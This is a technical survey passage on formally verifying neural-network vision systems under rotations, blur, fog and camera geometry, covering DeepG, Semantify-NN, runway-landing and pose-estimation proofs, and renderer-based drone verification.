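$$g(\mu) = 1.07 - 0.90\mu - \tilde{x}(\mu).$$

If the absolute slope of $g$ is at most $L$ on an interval of width $w$, then $g$ is at most its midpoint value plus $Lw/2$ everywhere on that interval. DeepG gets $L$ by applying interval arithmetic to the derivative. It repeatedly splits the interval with the highest bound until no bound exceeds the largest value found so far by more than a chosen tolerance. In the example, the violation is 0.08 and the tolerance is 0.02. DeepG lowers the line by both amounts, and the result, $0.97 - 0.90\mu$, is a valid lower bound for every angle from 0 to 45 degrees. Upper bounds work the same way. A poor choice of samples can make the final line looser, but the line is still sound.

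Balunović and colleagues passed these bounds to an existing network verifier and measured the share of correctly classified images whose label it could prove. For handwritten digits rotated by up to 30 degrees either way, the share was 87.8%, compared with 7.1% using intervals. For shifts of up to two pixels in each direction, it was 77.0%, compared with zero using intervals. When they instead applied linear relaxation to each operation separately, they could prove 14% of images for shifts of up to a quarter of a pixel, compared with 90% using DeepG, so most of the gain came from bounding the whole formula at once rather than from using linear bounds.

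Training mattered as much as the bounds. On an ordinarily trained network, DeepG proved only 12.0% of digits under the two-pixel shifts, but random trials found a misclassified shift for 52.0% of the digits, so no sound method could have proved more than 48%. Training on shifted digits and adversarial noise raised the proved share to 77.0%. For two larger networks, computing the pixel bounds took about 25 seconds on average, while running the network verifier took 528 seconds per image for one and 1,652 for the other.

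Semantify-NN, also from 2019, writes the transformation as extra layers in front of the network. Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations*, show that this is easy for colour and light. A change of contrast and brightness, cut off so that pixels stay between 0 and 1, needs just two ReLUs per pixel value:

$$\min(\max(\gamma x + \beta,\, 0),\, 1) = \max(0,\, \gamma x + \beta) - \max(0,\, \gamma x + \beta - 1).$$

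Hue works similarly, since the red, green and blue values rise and fall along straight lines as the hue goes round the colour wheel. The verifier then receives a slightly deeper network with one or two inputs instead of thousands. Any existing tool can process this network and split the range of its few inputs. Mohapatra and colleagues report that tools using this method verified ranges of variation two to three orders of magnitude wider than the same tools did with the equivalent pixel balls, and that splitting widened the ranges by another 100 to 300%.

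A verifier can handle whole-pixel shifts and square patches that cover part of the image by checking every case, because there are finitely many. Rotation angles are continuous, so testing even a million angles between 0 and 90 degrees proves nothing about the angles in between. Semantify-NN therefore represents rotation with dedicated layers, but these contain sines, products and absolute values, and the verifier has to relax each one. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026) note in *Certified geometric robustness* that this often leads to loose bounds, a problem that DeepG avoids.

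Later work on precision mostly kept DeepG's approach. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) replaces the single line on each side of a pixel's curve with several, using a modified form of the same sampling and correction. Cohen and colleagues at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA aimed for speed instead. The best line always touches at least one sample, since otherwise it could be moved closer. Their Super-DeepG therefore tries each sample as the touching point and computes the slope from a formula, which avoids solving a linear program. It also replaces the repeated splitting with a fixed grid of small intervals, so a graphics processor can treat all pixels at once.

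For digits rotated by up to 30 degrees, Super-DeepG proved the same 98 of 100 test images as DeepG, and took 0.40 seconds per image instead of 211. For small colour photographs rotated by up to 10 degrees, both proved 65 of 100, with Super-DeepG taking 7.6 seconds per image and DeepG 2,390. DeepG has no graphics-processor version and ran on an ordinary processor, so part of the 526-fold and 315-fold speedups is due to hardware. Both programs split the full range of rotation into one-degree intervals and prove each separately.

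The comparison with piecewise lines also depends on how finely the range is cut. On six-degree intervals, the piecewise method proved 91 of the digits and Super-DeepG proved 86. On one-degree intervals, Super-DeepG proved 98 and still took far less time than the 28.3 seconds per image published for the piecewise method. Simple bounds on narrow ranges therefore proved more in less time here. Finer cutting has limits, though. FGV, a verifier that relies on plain intervals and speed, proved at most 23 of the 100 colour photographs on a network that had not been trained to suit it, however finely it cut the range.

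Larger images are still hard to verify. On a TinyImageNet classifier without special training, Super-DeepG verified 18 of 100 images for rotations of up to 5 degrees. Cohen and colleagues want to apply the method to runway detection during landing. So far it covers only classifiers, and a detector must also locate the runway.

### Blur, haze and who sets the range

The same scheme covers weather and optical effects if someone supplies a formula for them. A proof's usefulness then depends on the range of the formula's parameter and on how that range was chosen.

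*Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* (2017) is an early example. It covers twelve transformations, among them several kinds of blur, in which each new pixel is a weighted average of its neighbours. Its ranges are lists of discrete settings, so each photograph has finitely many altered versions and, as Balunović and colleagues point out, a program can check them all. The proof covers only the listed settings, not a blur that falls between two of them.

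For haze, *DeepCert* (2021) blends the photograph with the colour of the fog, $C$:

$$x' = (1 - \epsilon)\,x + \epsilon\, C.$$

Setting $\epsilon = 0$ leaves the photograph unchanged, and raising it to 1 leaves only fog. In its test-based form, *DeepCert* produces a single altered image for each value of $\epsilon$. A verifier could cover a whole range of values exactly, because the altered images lie on a straight line between the photograph and the plain fog, and an ImageStar with one basis image describes that line. Choosing the largest $\epsilon$ is difficult. The formula has no term for visibility in metres, so an engineer can't take the right value from a weather report. It also adds the same amount of fog to every pixel, whereas real fog hides a distant car more than a near one.

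The best-founded range comes from measurements by a sensor's manufacturer. In *veriFIRE*, Refaeli, Swisa and colleagues (2026) study an airborne wildfire detector made by Elbit Systems. One network picks suspicious regions out of infrared images. A second, the one they verify, compares an earlier crop of the region with the current one and returns a confidence score. A distant new fire is smaller than a pixel, so its appearance depends almost entirely on how the sensor's optics blur a point of light. The manufacturer's model calculates the pixel values in a 5-by-5 patch from the fire's position within the central pixel and a blur width $\sigma$. In laboratory measurements, the model's error was negligible compared with the sensor's noise.

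The property has four inputs, each limited to a range. The position can be anywhere in the allowed part of the central pixel. The width $\sigma$ varies between sensor units because of production tolerances. The highest intensity follows from the limits of the sensor, and the lowest is one at which the network detected fires satisfactorily in random simulations. For every combination of inputs, the score must stay above the alarm threshold, which Refaeli and colleagues set from the false-alarm rate that operators will accept. Because the lowest intensity was chosen from tests of the network itself, the query checks whether the detection ability found in those samples holds everywhere between them.

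Verifiers can't process the manufacturer's simulation, so Refaeli and colleagues trained a small network to imitate it and placed that network in front of the detector. This is a learned variation, so a proof that uses it extends to the real optics only if the imitation is close enough. The network's inputs still have physical meanings, so engineers can set their ranges by measurement. If a network instead learned to add rain by training on pairs of dry and wet photographs, its inputs would have no units. Their range would have to come from the spread of the training pairs, and would exclude rain heavier than those pairs show.

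They also verified a simpler property, in which a fire pattern $t$ becomes stronger on a fixed background $b$. The image is $b + \alpha t$ with $\alpha \ge 1$, which one linear layer reproduces exactly. The property requires that the score never fall below its value at $\alpha = 1$. This is weaker than requiring the score to rise steadily, since it may rise and then fall partway back. The verifiers settled every intensity query in under five minutes. The blur queries, which had four inputs and an additional network, were substantially harder.

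### A separate layer for each object

All these methods transform the whole image at once, but in a control task the objects move separately, and their movements depend on the state. Estornell and colleagues therefore split the scene into layers like those in drawing software. Each layer holds one object and a mask, which is 1 where the object is opaque and 0 where the layer is transparent.

Their clearest example is Acrobot, an arm with two links. The first link turns about a fixed pivot, so its layer needs only a rotation by the angle $\theta_1$. The second link turns as well, but its joint sits at the end of the first and travels with it. If the first link is $r$ pixels long, the parameters of the two layers are

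$$\mu_1 = \theta_1, \qquad \mu_2 = (r\cos\theta_1,\; r\sin\theta_1,\; \theta_2),$$

which means that the second layer rotates by $\theta_2$ and then shifts to the end of the first link. (For this to be right, $\theta_2$ has to be the angle from a fixed direction, not from the first link.) The full state also includes two angular velocities, but these do not affect the picture. If $\theta_1$ lies between 45 and 50 degrees and $\theta_2$ between 10 and 13, those two ranges determine the whole image set.

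The layers then combine by transparency. With background $x_0$, link pictures $x_1$ and $x_2$, and masks $m_1$ and $m_2$, all after transformation, each pixel of the final image is

$$x = (1 - m_1)(1 - m_2)\,x_0 + (1 - m_2)\,m_1 x_1 + m_2 x_2.$$

Where the second link is opaque, $m_2 = 1$ and only $x_2$ remains. Where both masks are 0, the background shows. Interpolation makes the masks fractional along the edges of the links, and a pixel's mask value moves between 0 and 1 as an edge sweeps across it.

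Estornell and colleagues run DeepG on every layer and every mask to get bounds that are linear in the transformation parameters. The formula above multiplies the layers and masks together, so they use their modified CROWN to relax the products and get linear bounds on the finished picture. CROWN alone could in principle bound the rotations too, but they found that this can take too much memory and give useless bounds. They pass the picture bounds through the controller, a six-layer fully connected network, to get a range of actions, and then through the dynamics to get a box around the next states.

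In the experiments on CartPole, Pendulum and Acrobot, the scenes are simple drawings. On colour images of 100 by 100 pixels, the method computed useful reachable sets several steps ahead in all three. The boxes widened fastest for the angle of Acrobot's second link, which varies more than the first. Estornell and colleagues did not use the boxes to prove a safety requirement. They report how many seconds it takes to bound the images at each size:

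| Image size | Pendulum | CartPole | Acrobot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10×10 | 0.12 | 2.48 | 2.34 |
| 25×25 | 0.36 | 4.83 | 4.92 |
| 50×50 | 1.13 | 5.96 | 6.03 |
| 100×100 | 4.32 | 17.28 | 26.20 |

The number of pixels grows a hundredfold from the smallest image size to the largest, while the time grows by a factor of 7 to 36, so image size is not the main obstacle. These times exclude the controller and the dynamics. They also depend on the width of the starting box, because DeepG's correction step takes longer on wide ranges, and the boxes grow with every step of the loop.

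Someone has to separate the image into layers and specify how each layer moves with the state. For a drawn pole on a cart this takes little work, and the result can be used for any controller. Estornell and colleagues say that the approach suits training in simulation, and that a real scene would need further guarantees about how it differs from the simulation.

### Verifying all keypoints together

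The networks described so far return a label, a score or an action. A keypoint detector returns the pixel positions of many landmarks. Luo and Liu (2026), in *From Decoupled to Coupled*, verify a detector that finds 23 points on a parked aircraft. Another program uses these points to estimate the aircraft's position and orientation relative to the camera, so an error in one point matters only in combination with the errors in the others.

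An earlier method, which Luo and others published in 2025, gave every point its own fixed error allowance. The allowances have to be small enough that the estimate stays acceptable even if every point's error reaches its limit at once. Luo and Liu illustrate the drawback with two points whose four coordinate errors must add up to something between −1 and 1. Separate allowances can let one coordinate vary by a pixel, but then the other three must be exact. Such allowances rule out the case in which the first point moves one pixel left and the second moves one pixel right, although these errors cancel.

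The joint method keeps the combined constraint. The network produces a heatmap for each point, and the brightest pixel marks the point's position. A verifier first computes a zonotope that contains all heatmaps the image set can cause. An integer program then searches this zonotope for heatmaps whose brightest pixels together break the constraint. If it finds none, the property is proved. If it finds some, the case stays unresolved, because the zonotope also contains heatmaps that no image produces. The program would need 94,208 yes-or-no variables, one for each pixel in 23 heatmaps of 64 by 64, so Luo and Liu first discard pixels that can never be the brightest. In one setting, this left about 53 pixels on average.

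Their image sets are mixtures of photographs, not geometric transformations. They make one to four copies of the original, paste a person or vehicle into each at a random place, and include every weighted average of the original and the copies. The table gives the share of images proved, counting only those for which the detector was accurate enough on the original. "Sampled" is the share for which 100 random mixtures all met the requirement. The tolerances are for rotation about each axis and for position along the three axes.

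| Altered copies | Tolerance | Sampled | Proved jointly | Proved separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, object beside the aircraft | 10°; 4, 4, 20 m | 100% | 99.5% | 47.5% |
| One, object beside the aircraft | 5°; 2, 2, 10 m | 100% | 99.0% | 0% |
| One, object beside the aircraft | 2°; 0.8, 0.8, 4 m | 100% | 71.6% | 0% |
| One, object beside the aircraft | 1°; 0.4, 0.4, 2 m | 88.7% | 10.3% | 0% |
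| Four, objects overlapping the aircraft | 10°; 4, 4, 20 m | 100% | 51.6% | 31.0% |
| Four, objects overlapping the aircraft | 5°; 2, 2, 10 m | 100% | 46.8% | 0% |

The joint method is clearly better. For brightness changes of up to 2 levels out of 255, at the loosest tolerance, it verified 99.0% of images, while the separate method verified 54.5%. But the gap between the joint method's results and the sampled figures becomes large as the tolerance shrinks, which Luo and Liu attribute to slack in the zonotope. The joint method can also be slower. It took an average of 11.8 seconds per image in the table's first row, compared with 7.6 for the separate method, and 231 compared with 66 in the fifth row.

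The tolerances in metres and degrees are approximate, because Luo and Liu used a linear approximation to convert them to limits on pixel errors. The mixtures are also an unrealistic model of an airport, because averaging two photographs of a person in different places produces two faint people, not one person between those places. The proof therefore covers objects that fade in and out at fixed positions, but not people walking past the aircraft.

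### What the original picture did not record

Each pixel of a geometrically transformed image is a weighted average of pixels in the original, possibly lightened or darkened, so no choice of parameters can show a surface that the original did not contain. Rotation, for example, needs corner pixels from beyond the edge of the photograph. The interpolation formula that Cohen and colleagues use gives 0 for points well outside the image, so the corners turn black. This is harmless for a white digit on a black background, but for a photograph the proof covers black corners that a rotating camera would never produce and omits whatever the camera would have captured there.

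A photograph of a parked van taken from behind has no pixels showing the van's side, which comes into view as the camera moves past. Layers solve only part of this problem. When Acrobot's arm moves away, the background behind it appears correctly because the background layer is complete. But each layer is a flat picture, so a verifier needs a model of the van's shape and depth to render it from another angle.

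## Proofs that write the camera's geometry as a neural network

Anyone who knows an object's exact shape and position can calculate its image from any viewpoint, without altering an existing photograph. Yasser Shoukry and his co-authors have done this for runways and road signs. In their first camera paper, they wrote the calculation as a neural network with hand-set weights, so that an ordinary network verifier could analyse the camera and the controller together. Later papers use the same geometry to estimate the camera's position with a guaranteed bound on the error.

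### Where a point lands in the image

A pinhole camera is a dark box with a tiny hole in the front. Light from a point travels in a straight line through the hole and hits the back wall, a distance $f$ behind it. Suppose the point is $X$ metres to the side of the camera's axis and $Z$ metres ahead, and its image is at a distance $u$ from the centre of the wall. The ray forms two similar triangles, one outside the box with sides $X$ and $Z$ and one inside with sides $u$ and $f$. Therefore

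$$\frac{u}{f} = \frac{X}{Z}, \qquad u = \frac{fX}{Z}.$$

The vertical position is calculated the same way from the point's height. If $f$ is in pixels, so is $u$. For example, a camera with a focal length of 8 mm and pixels 0.015 mm wide has $f \approx 533$ pixels.

Suppose $f = 500$ pixels and a point on the runway's edge has $X = 10$ m. As the aircraft approaches from 1,000 to 900 m away, the point moves from $5000/1000 = 5.0$ to $5000/900 \approx 5.6$ pixels from the centre. As it approaches from 200 to 100 m, the point moves from 25 to 50 pixels. At a distance $Z$, a one-pixel movement corresponds to a change in distance of about $Z^2/(fX)$ metres, which is 200 m when $Z$ is 1,000 m and 2 m when $Z$ is 100 m.

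The range from 5.0 to 5.6 is exact because $u$ always grows as $Z$ shrinks. The division by $Z$ is difficult for a verifier. A ReLU network computes functions made of flat pieces, so it cannot exactly reproduce $fX/Z$, which is curved.

### Why a laser scanner was easier

The group first worked on a sensor that avoids this problem. Sun, Khedr and Shoukry (2018), in *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controlled Autonomous Systems*, consider a robot that moves among obstacles on a flat floor. Its LiDAR scanner sends out laser beams in fixed directions and measures how far each travels before it hits something. If a beam in direction $d$ hits a straight wall whose points $z$ satisfy $n \cdot z = c$, a robot at position $p$ measures the distance

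$$r = \frac{c - n \cdot p}{n \cdot d}.$$

The robot keeps a constant heading, as a quadrotor can, so the denominator is constant and $r$ is a linear function of the position plus a constant. A turning robot would change $d$. $r$ also has this form only because the obstacles are polygons; a round pillar would put a square root into the formula.

The formula changes only when the beam passes a corner and moves from one wall to another. Sun and colleagues therefore draw lines backwards from every corner along every beam direction. These lines divide the floor into regions, and within a region each beam hits only one wall. A solver then determines which regions the robot may enter next from each one, and a backward search from the obstacles finds the safe starting positions.

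Cutting the floor into regions does not help with a camera, because the division by distance is present in every region, however small.

### Drawing a runway with ReLUs

Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2022), in *NNLander-VeriF*, keep the division out of the network by describing the aircraft's state differently. Their scene contains only the two edge lines of a runway, 40 m apart and 3,000 m long. A pixel is 1 if a line crosses it and 0 otherwise. They replace the usual state variables (pitch angle, sideways position, height and distance) with the image positions of the two ends of a runway line, $(\zeta_1, \zeta_2)$ and $(\zeta_3, \zeta_4)$. The pinhole formula, including its division, converts the old description into the new one outside the network. They state that the conversion can be reversed, so a safety property proved in one description holds in the other.

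The network then only has to draw a straight line between two known points. It checks each pixel separately by testing whether the line crosses one of the pixel's four edges. A runway line crosses the edge between corners $A$ and $B$ if $A$ and $B$ lie on opposite sides of the runway line, and the ends of the runway line lie on opposite sides of the line through $A$ and $B$. The side on which $A$ lies is the sign of

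$$O_A = (\zeta_2 - \zeta_4)\,A_x + (\zeta_3 - \zeta_1)\,A_y + \zeta_5, \qquad \zeta_5 = \zeta_1\zeta_4 - \zeta_2\zeta_3.$$

The corner's coordinates never change, so they can serve as network weights. The only product of variables, $\zeta_5$, enters the network as a fifth input, and the rest is linear.

To compare two signs, the network computes $|a| + |b| - |a + b|$, which is zero if $a$ and $b$ have the same sign and positive if their signs differ. Each absolute value takes two ReLUs, since $|x| = \max(x, 0) + \max(-x, 0)$. For example, suppose the runway line runs from $(2, 2)$ to $(5, 4)$ and the pixel edge from $(3, 2)$ to $(3, 3)$. Then $\zeta_5 = -2$, $O_A = -2$ and $O_B = 1$. The comparison gives $2 + 1 - 1 = 2$, which is positive, so the pixel corners are on opposite sides of the runway line. The ends of the runway line are also on opposite sides of the pixel edge, so the line crosses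 the edge.

This takes 68 ReLUs per pixel for each runway line. Santa Cruz and Shoukry use images of 16 by 16 pixels, which need 17,408 ReLUs per line, while the controller has only two layers of 128. An image of 640 by 480 pixels would need about 21 million per line.

Santa Cruz and Shoukry state that the network produces the same image as the pinhole camera, but only the choice of lit pixels is the same, not their values. A ReLU network is continuous, so its output can't jump from 0 to 1 as a binary pixel does. In the layers they describe, a pixel's value grows gradually from zero as the line moves into the pixel. A proof about the combined network therefore covers these graded images, and modelling a camera that outputs only zeros and ones would require an additional threshold.

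### Finding the safe actions and checking each region

Joining the two networks gives a single network that takes the line's position in the image and returns a control action, the rate at which the aircraft changes its pitch. The aircraft flies at a constant 25 m/s, always heading towards the runway, and the controller acts ten times a second.

The verification first cuts the range of $\zeta_1$, $\zeta_2$ and $\zeta_3$ into cubes with sides of one pixel, which gives $16^3 = 4{,}096$ regions. Regions of equal size in the image can cover very different distances in metres. In the worked case above, the pixel between 5 and 6 covers 167 m (from 833 to 1,000 m), whereas the one between 50 and 51 covers about 2 m. The coarse resolution at long range suits a controller that acts on the image, since it can't tell those distances apart either.

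The next step is to find which actions are safe in each region. A program computes the action at the region's centre and the state that follows. Other states in the region may lead elsewhere because they start from a different place and the controller may act differently there. The effect of the starting place follows from the equations of motion, but the effect of the controller depends on how much the network's output varies within the region, and existing tools give only loose bounds on that. Santa Cruz and Shoukry therefore assume that the action differs from the one at the centre by at most $\mu$, and determine how large $\mu$ can be. For a given $\mu$, they build a table of every region that the aircraft could enter next from each region. A model checker, which searches all paths through the table, then looks for one that reaches an unsafe state. They tried seven values of $\mu$, starting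 at 0.1, and settled on 1.1. Each value took between 2,000 and 7,000 seconds.

It remains to show that the controller respects this limit. For each region $\Xi_i$ with centre $c_i$, the network verifier PeregriNN has to prove that

$$|N(\zeta) - N(c_i)| \le 1.1 \quad \text{for every } \zeta \in \Xi_i,$$

where $N$ is the combined network. This took 76 seconds per region on average, so checking all 4,096 regions in sequence would take about three and a half days. Santa Cruz and Shoukry report that the network was safe, but they show run times only for 100 random regions and for regions 1 to 500, and they give no proved share for the whole grid.

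The property is also much weaker than a safe landing. The only unsafe state is 800 m from the runway at a height of 200 m with a pitch of 1 radian (57 degrees), and the model checker covers 20 steps, or two seconds of flight. The limit of 1.1 is in radians per second, so the controller's pitch rate may differ from its value at the centre by up to 63 degrees per second. The framework can express stronger requirements, such as that the aircraft always touches down before the runway ends, but the experiment did not test them.

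### Certifying an estimate of the aircraft's position

*NNLander-VeriF* cannot handle anything else in the picture. *Certified Vision-based State Estimation for Autonomous Landing Systems using Reachability Analysis* (Santa Cruz and Shoukry, 2023) uses the same drawing network in reverse, to infer the state from a picture that also contains other objects.

They cut the state space into regions again. For each region, they compute which pixels a runway line could light up from any state in it. These pixels form a mask, which removes everything outside it from the camera's image. A second filter checks whether the remaining pixels form a line at an angle and position that the region allows. If a region passes, the aircraft must be in it. A separate, unverified network also estimates the state. The system keeps that estimate if it lies in the certified region and otherwise replaces it with the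 region's centre. The mask depends only on which pixels are certain to stay at zero, so it works even though the drawing network produces graded pixels.

The certified error is at most $4L_h\delta$, where $\delta$ is half the width of a region and $L_h$ is the largest change in the state for each pixel the line's ends move. Judging by the one point in the worked case, $L_h$ is a hundred times larger at 1,000 m than at 100 m, which makes the bound a hundred times larger for regions of the same size in the image.

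The guarantee assumes that nothing else in the picture looks like a runway and that no other object lights up pixels within the mask of the correct region. Santa Cruz and Shoukry tested the system on a model runway 20 cm wide and 30 cm long, using an event camera, a sensor whose pixels respond to changes in brightness and therefore mainly show edges. The camera was 1.6 to 1.8 m away, at a height of 0.8 to 1 m. Preparing the masks for 27 regions took about nine hours. They recorded 1,320 images of 640 by 480 pixels and report the errors for two, 0.0777 and 0.045, which they say are both below the certified limit. An ordinary line detector found several false runway lines in one of those images.

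### From two lines to flat polygons

A paper from January 2026 extends the approach to more complex shapes and to all six coordinates of the camera's pose, which are its position along three axes and its rotation about them. Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry (2026), in *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models*, allow any flat target made of convex polygons, such as a traffic sign or the painted stripes and numbers on a runway. A pixel is inside a convex polygon if it lies on the same side of every edge. With $a_i$ as the signed result for edge $i$, this holds exactly when

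$$\sum_i |a_i| = \Big|\sum_i a_i\Big|.$$

Santa Cruz and colleagues call the resulting network a geometric generative model. It draws the target from any pose. For images of 640 by 480 pixels, its largest layer has 6.1 million nodes for a simple road sign and 47 million for a set of runway markings with 19 polygons. They run the model only during preparation and use its pictures to train a second network, the encoder, which estimates the pose from an image.

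To bound the encoder's error, they test it on a dense grid of poses and add a margin for the gaps:

$$\text{error} \;\le\; \varepsilon + (\eta + \delta)(L_D L_E + 1) + L_E\sqrt{n}.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the largest error on the grid, $\eta$ is the grid's spacing, and $\delta$ is the largest distance between two poses that produce the same picture. $L_D$ is the most the picture can change per unit of camera movement, and $L_E$ is the most the estimate can change per unit of change in the picture. The last term covers disturbances that flip up to $n$ pixels, wherever they are. A large object in front of the target or a change in overall lighting can flip more than $n$ pixels, and Santa Cruz and colleagues exclude both. Other objects in the background are acceptable if few of their pixels fall within the mask.

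They computed the following bounds without pixel noise, using a grid spacing of 50 mm and 5 degrees:

| Target | Size | Camera distance | Largest error on the grid | Published bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-vehicle sign | 36 × 41 cm | 0.35 to 1.5 m | 375 mm; 16.0° | 434 mm; 21.8° |
| Model runway markings | 30 × 10 cm | 1.2 to 4 m | 1,963 mm; 24.5° | 2,033 mm; 31.5° |

Even at face value, these bounds are wide, and the one for the runway markings is almost seven times the length of the target. The argument for the bounds also has a gap. Santa Cruz and colleagues set $L_D = 1$, but a binary picture changes by whole pixels. At some poses an arbitrarily small camera movement flips a pixel, so no finite $L_D$ exists. The published numbers are inconsistent with each other. For the sign, $L_D L_E$ is 0.165, so the estimate can move by at most 16.5 cm when the camera moves a metre. The error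 would then have to exceed 400 mm at one end of that movement, but the largest error they measured is 375 mm. They also take $\delta$ as zero because no two poses on the grid gave the same picture, although they point out that poses less than a pixel apart inevitably give the same one.

The bounds in the table are therefore not proved. The later tests don't show whether the bounds hold anyway, because Santa Cruz and colleagues drew the test poses from the same grid, where by definition no error can exceed $\varepsilon$. The tests do measure how the encoder performs on about 1.6 million synthetic pictures of the sign and 5.8 million of the runway markings. Santa Cruz and colleagues also compared the encoder with standard geometric methods on 20,000 of the sign pictures. The encoder's median position error was 57 mm. The best of the standard methods had a median of 3.7 mm, but it returned a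 usable pose for only 84% of the pictures and sometimes mistook the sign's orientation, with errors of up to 66 degrees. The encoder always returned a usable pose, and its orientation error never exceeded 12 degrees.

The tests with real images are smaller. Corners of the road sign in the model's images were up to about 3 pixels from where they appeared in the camera's images. A test with other objects in view used the model runway. This test has the same pose range, number of regions and number of frames as the 2023 experiment, so both may use the same recording. The paper shows the estimated poses and errors for 12 of the test's 1,320 frames.

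### Returning a set of poses

*Perception with Guarantees* (Ladner, Shoukry and Althoff, 2026), published a month later, avoids the gap by bounding the images directly. It divides the six-dimensional pose space into boxes and computes, for each box and each corner of the target, a region of the image guaranteed to contain that corner. It represents these regions with polynomial zonotopes, which extend zonotopes by allowing the weights to be multiplied together, as the formulas for rotation require. The corner regions determine every pixel the target could light up from any pose in the box.

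When an image arrives, the program discards every box of poses that could not have produced it. In each remaining box, the lit pixels limit where each corner of the target can be, which rules out part of the box. The poses that remain must include the true one. The method can also allow for uncertainty in the focal length and in the target's dimensions.

Ladner and colleagues tested this on 138 event-camera images of a slow-vehicle sign, and the computed set contained the true pose every time. They allowed for up to 1% noisy pixels, or 3,072 per image, a limit they had set empirically. The set filled 5.5% of the pose space on average, or 1.2% after basic noise removal, and took two to three seconds to compute. Because the pose space has six dimensions, even a box with 1.2% of its volume would span about 48% of the range in each dimension if it had shrunk evenly. The range was a metre along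 each axis, so almost half a metre of uncertainty would remain. In simulated landings, the set shrank to between 0.16% and 0.64% of the volume, depending on the target, and again always contained the true pose.

The proof requires the target to be clearly visible and its edges to be complete. Noise may add pixels anywhere or remove them from the target's interior, but not from its outline.

### What a picture made of lines leaves out

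These methods put every line in the right place for every pose in the range, but a real runway also has tyre marks and cracks, with grass and taxiways beside it. The proof for the landing controller covers none of these, since its model can draw only the two edge lines. Santa Cruz and Shoukry name the lack of image noise as a limitation.

The pose estimators tolerate some shadow and glare, depending on where it appears. A shadow whose edge is two pixels wide and crosses the whole image adds about 1,280 pixels, which is within the noise limit of Ladner and colleagues. In the 2023 system, the same shadow breaks an assumption if it touches the runway, and a long straight shadow beside the runway might be mistaken for one of its edges. Glare is worse for the method of Ladner and colleagues, because the guarantee no longer applies if glare hides even a few pixels of the sign's outline. The system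 can't reliably detect such cases during operation, because that requires the outline's expected position, which depends on the pose being estimated.

A pinhole camera always shows a straight line as straight, but a real lens bends it slightly. If the lens shifts points outwards by 1%, a point 300 pixels from the centre is off by 3 pixels. Calibration removes most of this error, and a proof would need to allow for the rest. Allowing for an uncertain focal length isn't enough, because changing the focal length stretches the whole picture evenly and doesn't curve straight lines.

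All the tests on real images used an event camera. In the January 2026 work, a program also averaged ten frames, converted the result to black and white, and removed small specks before passing it to the estimator. A controller that takes ordinary colour images as input needs a camera model that also predicts the brightness and colour of every surface. Meshes and splats do this for a reconstructed scene, and learned generators approximate it from examples.

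## Proofs over every view of a three-dimensional scene

Renderers, such as the programs that draw video games, are camera models that predict the colour of every surface. They compute an image from a description of a scene and a camera position. One group centred on the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore and another at the University of Illinois have extended renderers to take a whole region of camera positions, so that the output covers every image the camera could take there.

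### Positions that share one picture

In *Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems*, Habeeb, Deka and colleagues (2023) describe a scene as a list of coloured triangles, the usual format in computer graphics. Their renderer projects the three corners of each triangle into the image, rounds them to whole pixels, and fills in every pixel whose centre lies inside the rounded triangle. Where triangles overlap, the pixel takes the colour of the nearest one.

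The image therefore depends only on which pixel each corner falls in. If the camera moves so little that every corner stays in its pixel, the image doesn't change. Habeeb and colleagues use the term "image-invariant region" for a set of camera positions that all produce the same image.

In the runway models, the pinhole formula's division by distance was the main difficulty. Here it disappears. Suppose a corner is $X$ metres to the side of the camera's axis and $Z$ metres ahead, and the focal length is $f$ pixels. The corner falls in pixel column $a$ exactly when

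$$a \le \frac{fX}{Z} < a + 1, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad aZ \le fX < (a+1)Z.$$

On the right, $a$ is a known whole number, while $X$ and $Z$ change linearly with the camera's position, so both conditions are linear. The pixel's row gives two more linear conditions. Together, the conditions describe a solid with flat sides, which standard geometry software can store, move and intersect. Triangles that extend beyond the picture need extra conditions, because the points where the border cuts their edges must also stay in their pixels.

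The camera in the experiments records images of 49 by 49 pixels and has a horizontal focal length of about 68 pixels. The image of a corner 20 m ahead shifts by one pixel column for every 29 cm the camera moves sideways.

### Moving whole regions through the scene

The system under test is a quadcopter that follows a road. A network classifies each image as "turn left", "go straight" or "turn right". In the model, the drone always faces the same way, and the command sets its direction of flight, either straight ahead or 30 degrees to one side. It starts anywhere in a cube with sides of 1 cm and must fly 9.5 m without touching a triangle.

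The group's tool, AIRVERIF, uses a solver to pick a position in the cube. It computes the invariant region around that position, renders one image and runs the network once. Every position in the region gives the same image and therefore the same command, so the whole region moves together. AIRVERIF checks whether the volume the region sweeps through hits a triangle. The solver then picks a position outside the regions already covered, and AIRVERIF repeats these steps until no such position is left. After the move, each region overlaps several new invariant regions, and AIRVERIF repeats the process for each moved region.

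This method treats the network as a black box, so it needs no bound propagation and works with networks of any size and layer type. It admits no spurious images. For the modelled drone, AIRVERIF reports "safe" exactly when every run is safe. In principle it always finishes, because each command moves the drone forward by at least a fixed distance.

The same regions help with falsification. A second algorithm first explores regions in which the network's command points towards nearby obstacles, and it keeps searching after each collision. Habeeb and colleagues compared it with ordinary simulations that used the same priorities but started from random points, running each method for 30 minutes per scene. In seven scenes with rare collisions, the simulations found none, while the region search found between 1 and 12. In two scenes with many collisions, the simulations did better, finding 23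 collisions against 8 in one scene and 15 against 3 in the other. Simulating a run takes much less computation than analysing a region, so regions are worthwhile only when failures are hard to find by chance.

### Too many regions

A single corner rarely splits a 1 cm cube, but a scene with hundreds of corners usually has some that do. Each split is a plane, and $n$ planes can cut the cube into up to $(n^3 + 5n + 6)/6$ pieces, which is 176 for 10 planes and 166,751 for 100. Movement multiplies the number of pieces further. If each piece overlapped ten new ones after every step, there would be ten billion pieces after ten steps.

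A modified version of AIRVERIF limits this growth by grouping all regions that lead to the same command. It encloses each group in a convex hull, the smallest solid without dents that contains them, and moves the hull as one region. Because the hull may contain positions that lead to a different command, the tool traces any collision with a triangle back to check whether a starting position really leads there.

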